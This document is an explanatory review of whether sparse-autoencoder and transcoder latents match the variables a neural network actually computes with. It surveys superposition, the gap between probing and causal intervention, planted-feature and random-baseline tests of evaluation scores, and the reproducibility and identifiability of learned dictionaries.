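# Do sparse-autoencoder features match the variables a neural network uses?

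## Learned dictionaries and the claims made from them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, in terms of the numbers inside it. Researchers have to work this out after training, because developers design only the training process, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, and not the procedure the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning as the most popular unsupervised method for taking a network apart. Its standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a short list of learned units. Researchers label each unit in words, such as "French text" or "plural subject", and use the labels to explain the network's behaviour. An explanation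 can be wrong even when the labels are apt, if the units are not the quantities the network computes with.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole network. The network's activations at any point are the values it computes there for a given input.

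The field's working assumption is that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activation vectors. A neuron is the special case where that direction lies along a coordinate axis, so researchers first hoped to interpret networks neuron by neuron. This sometimes works in image classifiers. For example, many early neurons in the image network InceptionV1 clearly respond to curves. It is harder in language models, where neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a condition known as polysemanticity.

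Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a reason. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. Interference is less of a problem if the features are sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. They called this superposition and produced it by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four,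 arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of how features can be recovered from fewer numbers than there are features. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each 0 or 1, share a single number $h=f_1-f_2$. The positive part of $h$ gives $f_1$, and the positive part of $-h$ gives $f_2$. Both values are right unless both features are 1, in which case $h$ is 0 and both features look absent. If each feature is on 1 percent of the time, this nonlinear readout misses only about 1 percent of the variance. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance.

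Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, which is why researchers long treated single neurons as unreadable. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two perfectly separate features, rotated by 45 degrees against the neuron axes, also make every neuron respond to both. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues have since found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

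### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks because they had chosen them. For a language model nobody has the list, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover it from activations alone. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a much longer vector $f$ with $M$ entries, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

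$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent. Each latent has a direction, a column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector. Many papers call a latent a feature, but Sharkey and colleagues note that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings, including something the network itself represents.

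Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for using one fewer. The natural penalty is L0, the number of latents with non-zero activation, which papers usually report as an average over many tokens. Fewer active latents mean a worse reconstruction, so every SAE trades accuracy against sparsity. Neither term depends on how the network later uses $x$.

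Versions of the SAE differ mainly in $\sigma$, the function that determines which latents stay on. Suppose four latents have the values 4, 1.5, 0.3 and −2 before $\sigma$. ReLU sets negative values to zero and returns 4, 1.5, 0.3 and 0, so weak spurious activations like the 0.3 remain unless a penalty reduces them. L0 is hard to use as that penalty because it is a count, which changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The usual replacement is L1, the sum of the activations, but it causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE understates every latent it uses. If a latent with a direction of length 1 should have activation $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives $f=a-\lambda/2$.

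*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. With $k=2$, the example becomes 4, 1.5, 0 and 0. The researcher can set L0 directly, without a penalty, but every token then gets the same number of latents, even when fewer would be enough. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. With all thresholds at 2, the example becomes 4, 0, 0 and 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds by penalizing L0 itself, using an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones at equal sparsity.

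No version of the sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Transcoders, circuits and error nodes

An SAE describes the activations at one place. A transcoder imitates what happens between two places. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the encoder and decoder but changed the target: the transcoder takes the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output. Its loss is

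$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1,$$

where $z(x)$ holds the latent activations. One can then cut the MLP out of the network and put the transcoder in its place.

The new target makes circuits much easier to draw. A circuit is a graph of the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, with edges for the influence of one part on another. Between an SAE latent before an MLP and an SAE latent after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection differs from input to input. Transcoder latents connect by a plain product. Latent $i$ in an early layer contributes

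$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to latent $j$ in a later layer at the same token, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder direction of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product comes from the weights and holds for every input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. A latent there reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones, so the estimate for layer $\ell$ sums contributions from every layer up to it:

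$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues use such a transcoder to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The weight of each edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt so that these contributions add linearly.

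Error nodes exist because one can always write an activation as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

by letting $\varepsilon$ be whatever the dictionary leaves over. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat $\varepsilon$ as a node of the circuit alongside the latents and measure its effect on the output in the same way. In an attribution graph an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the transcoder gives no account of where the leftover came from. Once the errors are back in, the substitute reproduces the original's activations and outputs on the prompt exactly. It does so by construction, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the match does not guarantee a common mechanism.

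### What counts as a variable

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property of the input from the activations. A high score means that the property is decodable, i.e. that the activations contain enough information to recover it. It does not show that later layers use that information, which may be "leftover" from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported similar probe scores for a linguistic property whether or not the network's task required it. A low score does not show that the information is absent, either. A linear probe does badly on the two features sharing one number, although both values are present.

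To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. In ablation, they set a component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure the change in the output. In patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching on an image network they had trained to count one to ten shapes without error. The network divides an image into patches and has one extra token from which it produces the answer. In the last layers, probes on image patches containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90 percent of the time, but patching the activations there did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but patching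 the activations there did change the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the count has already moved to the answer token by the last layers, so the copies left on the image patches no longer affect the answer.

A variable is a quantity that the network computes and later steps use. Changing it must also change the output as the hypothesis predicts, which is the hardest condition to meet. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying. It uses an interchange intervention, which is patching where the hypothesis predicts the new output. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If the supposed carry from the second run is copied into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Any other wrong answer would show that the component affects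 the output but is not simply the carry. The share of trials that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a supervised search reached 65 percent at its best layer. Either the search missed part of the variable or the model does not add exactly by carrying.

A variable need not sit in any one unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It answers "true" only when both inputs, $p$ and $q$, are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

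$$h_1=p\cos 20^\circ-q\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=p\sin 20^\circ+q\cos 20^\circ,$$

and the answer is "true" when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Run it on $p=0$, $q=1$ and copy in $h_1$ from a run where both inputs are 1. If $h_1$ were the variable $p$, the answer would become "true". The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". Undo the rotation first, swap the first coordinate, then rotate again, and the answer changes as it should. The variable was there as a direction, and a search confined to single units would have missed it. The method of Geiger and colleagues, distributed alignment search, learns the right rotation by gradient descent, but it needs a hypothesis to aim at. An SAE needs none, which is much of its appeal.

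### Five claims

Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from a dictionary. Five are relevant here, ordered from weakest to strongest for a latent labeled X.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The latent marks property X of the input | Labelled inputs, some of them chosen to break the label |
| Influence | Changing the latent changes the output | Ablation or steering, with random latents for comparison |
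| Identity | The latent is the variable the network uses for X | Interchange interventions with outcomes predicted in advance |
| Mechanism | The graph of latents is the way the network reaches its output | Predicting the original network's response to new interventions |
| Absence | No latent for X is active, so the network is not computing X | Evidence that the dictionary would contain X if the network computed it |

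Shi and colleagues set out a similar scale of six levels, running from a feature's statistical presence in the activations to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They add that the levels do not form a chain of implications, so a claim can hold at one level and fail at an adjacent one.

Latents that detect a concept without influencing the model's output are easy to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that evidence about when a latent is active cannot establish what it contributes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, which they told to respond incorrectly to factual statements. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how closely each latent's direction aligns with the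 probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False is to the latent. The top 200 of the two rankings had 22 latents in common. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both changed the answer on 13 percent of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27 percent. Ablating latents that only aligned with the probe changed the answer on 6 percent, and ablating random ones on 1 percent. Across five resamples, the gap between latents high on both rankings and those that only aligned with the probe was narrower, about 10.5 percent against 5.9, but the order never changed.

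Even the effective latents have not been shown to be the network's variable for truth. On 800 statements, ablating 16 of them changed the answer from True to False 86 times and from False to True 4 times. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the ablation removes evidence for "True" and so pushes answers toward False. This shows that the latents affect the answer. To show that they are the variable for truth, one would have to replace their values with those from a statement of opposite truth and find that the answer changes to match, in both directions.

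For whole graphs, the common score is circuit faithfulness. Marks and colleagues ablate everything outside a circuit $C$ and compute

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour (how much more likely the model makes "are" than "is", for example), $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone accounts for the behaviour. If the nodes come from a transcoder, however, the score leaves open whether the original network takes the same steps. That further property is mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues test for it by perturbing latents and comparing how the substitute and the original respond.

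The absence claim depends on the dictionary being complete. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, a concept of practical interest has no small set of latents corresponding to it. For instance, SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat data have them. Sharkey and colleagues also list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning among the field's goals, and a monitor that raises no alarm is reassuring only if the absence claim holds.

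### One activation, three dictionaries

A small calculation shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and let the activation be $x=3u+2v+0.5w$. Suppose the next step outputs ten times the coefficient of $w$, which is 5 here. That coefficient is then the only variable the output depends on.

In the first case, an absent variable, the dictionary has latents for $u$ and $v$ but none for $w$. It reconstructs $3u+2v$ and leaves an error of $0.5w$. The squared error is 0.25, about 1.9 percent of the squared length of $x$ (9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25), so the reconstruction looks excellent. But replacing $x$ with it drops the output from 5 to 0. Training can easily produce such a dictionary. Under an L0 penalty, a third latent would reduce the squared error on this input by 0.25 and add $\lambda$ to the penalty, so including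 it would increase the total loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. A circuit graph would show no edge from either latent to the output, which would come entirely from an error node. Someone who read only the latents would conclude that the network was not computing $w$, although a probe on $x$ could recover it exactly.

Adding a latent along $w$ gives the expected results. Its activation is 0.5, ablating it makes the output 0, and raising it to 0.8 makes the output 8.

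Another dictionary keeps $v$ but replaces $u$ and $w$ with the directions $d_1=(u+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d_2=(u-w)/\sqrt{2}$, whose latents have activations of about 2.47 and 1.77. As before, the reconstruction is perfect and three latents are active. Neither new latent tracks $w$, whose coefficient is the difference between the two activations, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Ablating the latent for $d_1$ changes the output from 5 to −12.5, and ablating the one for $d_2$ changes it to 17.5. Both latents easily pass a test of influence, and both would probably be labeled "$u$", because they are strongly active when $u$ is. The variable $w$ is distributed across the two latents, and only an intervention that raises one while lowering the other isolates it. Training would tend to avoid this particular dictionary if $u$ often occurred without $w$, since $u$ alone would then take two latents. Real dictionaries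 split variables in less symmetrical ways. In absorption, for example, a general latent stays off because a more specific one carries its direction.

### Representation and computation

In August 2025, Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that how much harm a poor dictionary does depends on what it models. "When one models representation, much can be forgiven," Olah wrote. An SAE supplies a set of axes for describing activations. If the latents are readable and explain the activations, a bad choice of axes makes the computation hard to follow but does not mislead. A transcoder models computation. Its latents can be readable and its predictions accurate on familiar inputs even if it computes those predictions differently from the network, and the two may then give different results on unfamiliar inputs. Olah admits having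 underestimated in 2024 how large a change the move from SAEs to transcoders was.

A transcoder has to match the network's true state after every layer, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the network's. Similarly, two sorting algorithms with identical memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But Olah built an example where the computations do diverge, in which a transcoder for a network that computes absolute values memorises one repeated input.

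Olah sorts the objections to SAEs and transcoders into two kinds, mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity. A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it captures the true mechanism, and one that doesn't defeats the purpose of the exercise. It is simple if it captures the mechanism in its cleanest form. A dictionary that approximates a continuous range of values with many separate latents would fail on simplicity, which Olah regards as more of a hindrance to understanding. The note is explicitly preliminary, and Olah grants that many objections involve both.

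The dictionary with $d_1$ and $d_2$ fits the milder heading, since the two latents together contain all the information. The dictionary without $w$ is harder to excuse because its latents omit the only part of the activation that the output depends on, even though they explain 98 percent of the activation and so fall under Olah's leniency. An SAE that doesn't model any computation can still mislead in this way if someone concludes from it that a variable is absent.

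## Tests with planted features, random weights and repeated training

Researchers have no list of a network's true features, so they judge dictionaries by indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. In sparse probing, researchers train a probe to detect a concept from only the few latents most related to it. In causal editing, they change latents to alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, and check that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. Researchers have tested whether good scores on all of these measures show that a dictionary has found the network's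 own features. They ran these tests on artificial activations, where they know the features, and on dictionaries with random parts.

### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together, each with a random positive strength. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of planted directions and the sparsity of the data. For each planted direction, they found the closest latent and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They looked for values above 0.8. By chance, the closest of 3,200 random directions would usually be below 0.4.

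When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. These were JumpReLU, Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each input. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK succeeded on the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the softer sparsity rules allow more alternative solutions.

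Real features probably differ widely in frequency. In a second version of the test, the most common planted features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Although all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Missing the rare features barely lowers the explained variance because they contribute so little activity. A short calculation shows that, with these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activity and the rarer half for less than 1 percent.

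The planted features occur independently of each other, which should make them easier to separate than real ones. But the test may be too hard in another way, because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every 5 dimensions. A typical SAE in the same study uses 160 latents for a real activation with 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14.

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, is closer to what people expect of a language model. It has 16,384 features, some much more frequent than others, and about two thirds of them form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. SAEs can still reconstruct the data well here without recovering the true features well. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the benchmark, a TopK SAE explained 89.7 percent of the variance, and the mean cosine similarity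 between true and learned features was 0.64. A BatchTopK SAE with five times as many active latents explained 89.1 percent, but its mean similarity was only 0.49.

### How well the scores track the truth

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores used to evaluate SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (May 2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added an "oracle" whose directions are true features and whose activations are always right. A good score should rise with the true quality of the SAE and be highest for the oracle.

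Sparse probing ranked SAEs fairly well. With four latents per probe, its ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking by how closely learned directions matched the true ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 16 latents, it barely distinguished between SAEs, because nearly all of them let the probe detect single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the mean similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

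Spurious correlation removal did much worse. It ablates latents to remove a bias from a deliberately biased probe. At its standard setting, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower (correlation −0.64). A related score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether ablating a few latents damages the probe for one class but not the others. At its standard setting, it did not correlate with how well the SAEs matched the true directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents ablated, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either score.

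Even the better scores often can't distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best result may be due largely to a lucky random seed.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against planted features, because such features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on a real language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. If a score detects learned features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher on it.

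With a *frozen decoder*, the latents keep random directions, and the encoder only learns when to use them. With a *frozen encoder*, what each latent responds to is random, while its threshold and its decoder direction still learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

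| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. TopK did best on planted features, but here its frozen versions came about as close to the ordinary SAE as those of the other designs.

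Across three layers in two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is based on comparing the ordinary SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score.

The meaning of the small gaps depends on which parts of each baseline can still learn. Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a trainable encoder, so its good results show that these two scores are nearly unaffected by the latents' directions. This is a serious flaw if the scores are used as evidence about directions. The results do not show that random latents are interpretable, since only about 30 percent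 of latents score above 0.7 on automated interpretability when the encoder is random.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because each latent can turn a long way toward a true feature within the 0.8 limit. A unit vector can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, and the causal editing score fell only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.68. But even the 0.95 limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a direction at right angles to the starting one.

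A weakness of causal editing is that an edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so edits with either kind of dictionary probably had little effect.

The experiment shows that a high score on these measures doesn't prove that a dictionary's directions are the network's own, because a dictionary can score well even when its directions are partly or wholly random. The evidence still suggests that trained SAEs learn something, since the frozen decoder leaves nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that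 anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap between them and the new SAE on each score.

They also cite a 2025 test in which Heap and colleagues randomised the weights of transformers, instead of the dictionary, and found that SAEs still yielded features. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the patterns must come from the text or the architecture. A label like "French text" could still correctly describe when a latent is active, but the latent would not match any learned variable.

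In a dictionary with thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to correct for this by pairing each latent with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates its correlations with the other latents but has no independent link to the label. Of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open model, 129 predicted whether a film review was positive better than their knockoffs did, with an expected false discovery rate of 10 percent. Enkhbayar describes the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far because a latent that accurately represents dates would also fail a test about sentiment.

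### Matching directions that never activate

Even a latent that points in exactly the right direction may not have the effect its label suggests. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions. The network kept only the 22 most important features. Bal then trained a good TopK SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest direction, and ablated that latent while the feature was present.

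Some ablations had no effect because the latent had never been active. Bal calls such matches causally inert. They made up 2 of 22 matches in the good SAE (9 percent) and 17 of 22 in the poor one (77 percent). The abstract applies the 77 percent to features that passed the usual threshold for recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but most of the 17 matches were below that threshold and were just the closest latents available. In a second run with stricter controls on randomness, 18 features passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and 3 of them were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

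All five inert matches in the second run have the same cause. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE gave each pair a single latent. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, it responded to one feature of the pair and did not activate for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign, as such comparisons often do, so both features counted as recovered. A signed comparison would have rejected all five matches, so the inert rate depends partly on the matching rule.

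The silent features still show that a latent can steer a feature well without detecting it. When Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the silent feature rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average, yet anyone monitoring the latent's activation would never have seen the feature. Bal's only check on a real model was small, covering 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Seven had a latent that passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert.

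### Training the same dictionary twice

If latents are the network's own variables, two training runs on the same activations should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one by similarity, and according to Chanin, the SAEs shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether two runs also use the same latents on the same input. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity between paired directions was 0.81, so the dictionaries looked fairly alike. But only 40 percent of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. Each run activates 40 latents per input, so the two share about 23, and an explanation based on one run would include about 17 latents whose partners are inactive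 in the other.

Training on more data makes an SAE's dictionary more reproducible, even when the usual scores barely improve. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million.

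Without the similarity requirement, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of latents even at 5 million tokens, but these partners can have little in common. In another SAE from the study, a latent for medical words such as "cancer" had a partner that responds to mathematical expressions and code. The agreement may also make the method look slightly better than it is. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

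### When the answer is unique

Mathematicians knew conditions for a unique sparse description long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Suppose the dictionary $D$ is fixed and two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active latents, both reconstruct $x$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Suppose also that no group of $2k$ directions comes close to cancelling out, meaning that $\lVert Dv\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for some $\gamma>0$ and every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Then

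$$\lVert z-z'\rVert\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\lVert D(z-z')\rVert\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The two codes must be identical if reconstruction is perfect, but otherwise they can differ, and by more when $\gamma$ is small.

An SAE must also learn $D$, which requires further conditions. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs that meet the first four conditions below will nearly agree on both directions and activations, apart from order and sign. The last condition is a practical requirement, because training has to find such a solution.

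| Condition | How language models and their SAEs fall short |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction is accurate on almost every input | The ordinary SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues left 11 to 20 percent of the variance unexplained |
| Directions in use do not nearly cancel | SAEs often learn pairs of almost opposite directions, because activations cannot be negative |
| Features occur in varied combinations | A specific feature may never occur without a more general one |
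| Strengths vary freely within each combination | Nobody can check this without knowing the features |
| Training finds the best solution, and the encoder can compute it | The search problem is hard in general, and the usual encoder has only one nearly linear step |

The varied-combinations condition fails for anything hierarchical. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss an identity that shows the consequence. Let a general feature have strength $z_g$ and direction $a_g$, and let a specific one, which never occurs alone, have $z_s$ and $a_s$. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

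$$z_g a_g+z_s a_s=(z_g+\lambda z_s)\,a_g+z_s\,(a_s-\lambda a_g).$$

Both sides describe the same activation with the same latents active on the same inputs, so neither reconstruction nor L0 favours one over the other. Interventions distinguish them. If "fruit" is the general feature and "apple" the specific one, each with strength 1, ablating the "apple" latent on the left leaves $a_g$, the fruit component at its original strength. On the right, with $\lambda=0.5$, the same ablation leaves $1.5a_g$, which is 50% more than in the original activation.

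Nelson and colleagues tried to repair some of the failures by allowing negative activations, penalising groups of directions that nearly cancel, and giving the encoder five steps instead of one. On planted features, the three changes together raised the overlap between two runs from 11 percent to 99.7 percent. The planted strengths could be negative, however, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, negative activations alone raised the overlap from 40 to 63 percent. Adding the other two changes gave the best reconstruction of any version but lowered the overlap to 38 percent.

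### Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of latents a researcher chooses to train also affects what they represent. A broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, found latents that decompose further, and concluded that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis".

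Peng and colleagues give a clear example of such a latent. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In a dictionary of 131,072, these have separate latents. Peng and colleagues nevertheless reach the opposite conclusion to Leask and colleagues, namely that basic features exist and that small dictionaries sometimes have to merge them.

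They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ feature directions, that these directions do not nearly cancel, and that the inputs explore every combination of $K$ features. They then prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer latents per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. A further theorem implies that a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones if it uses a suitable number of latents per input, and that larger dictionaries should recover more of the rest. This would explain why dictionaries differ mainly in their rarer latents. It also fits the planted-feature test with unequal frequencies, where the SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones.

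Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match (similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding a dataset's main directions. Some general latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, as the theory predicts. This stopped when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest, so some reported splitting may come from too strict a sparsity setting.

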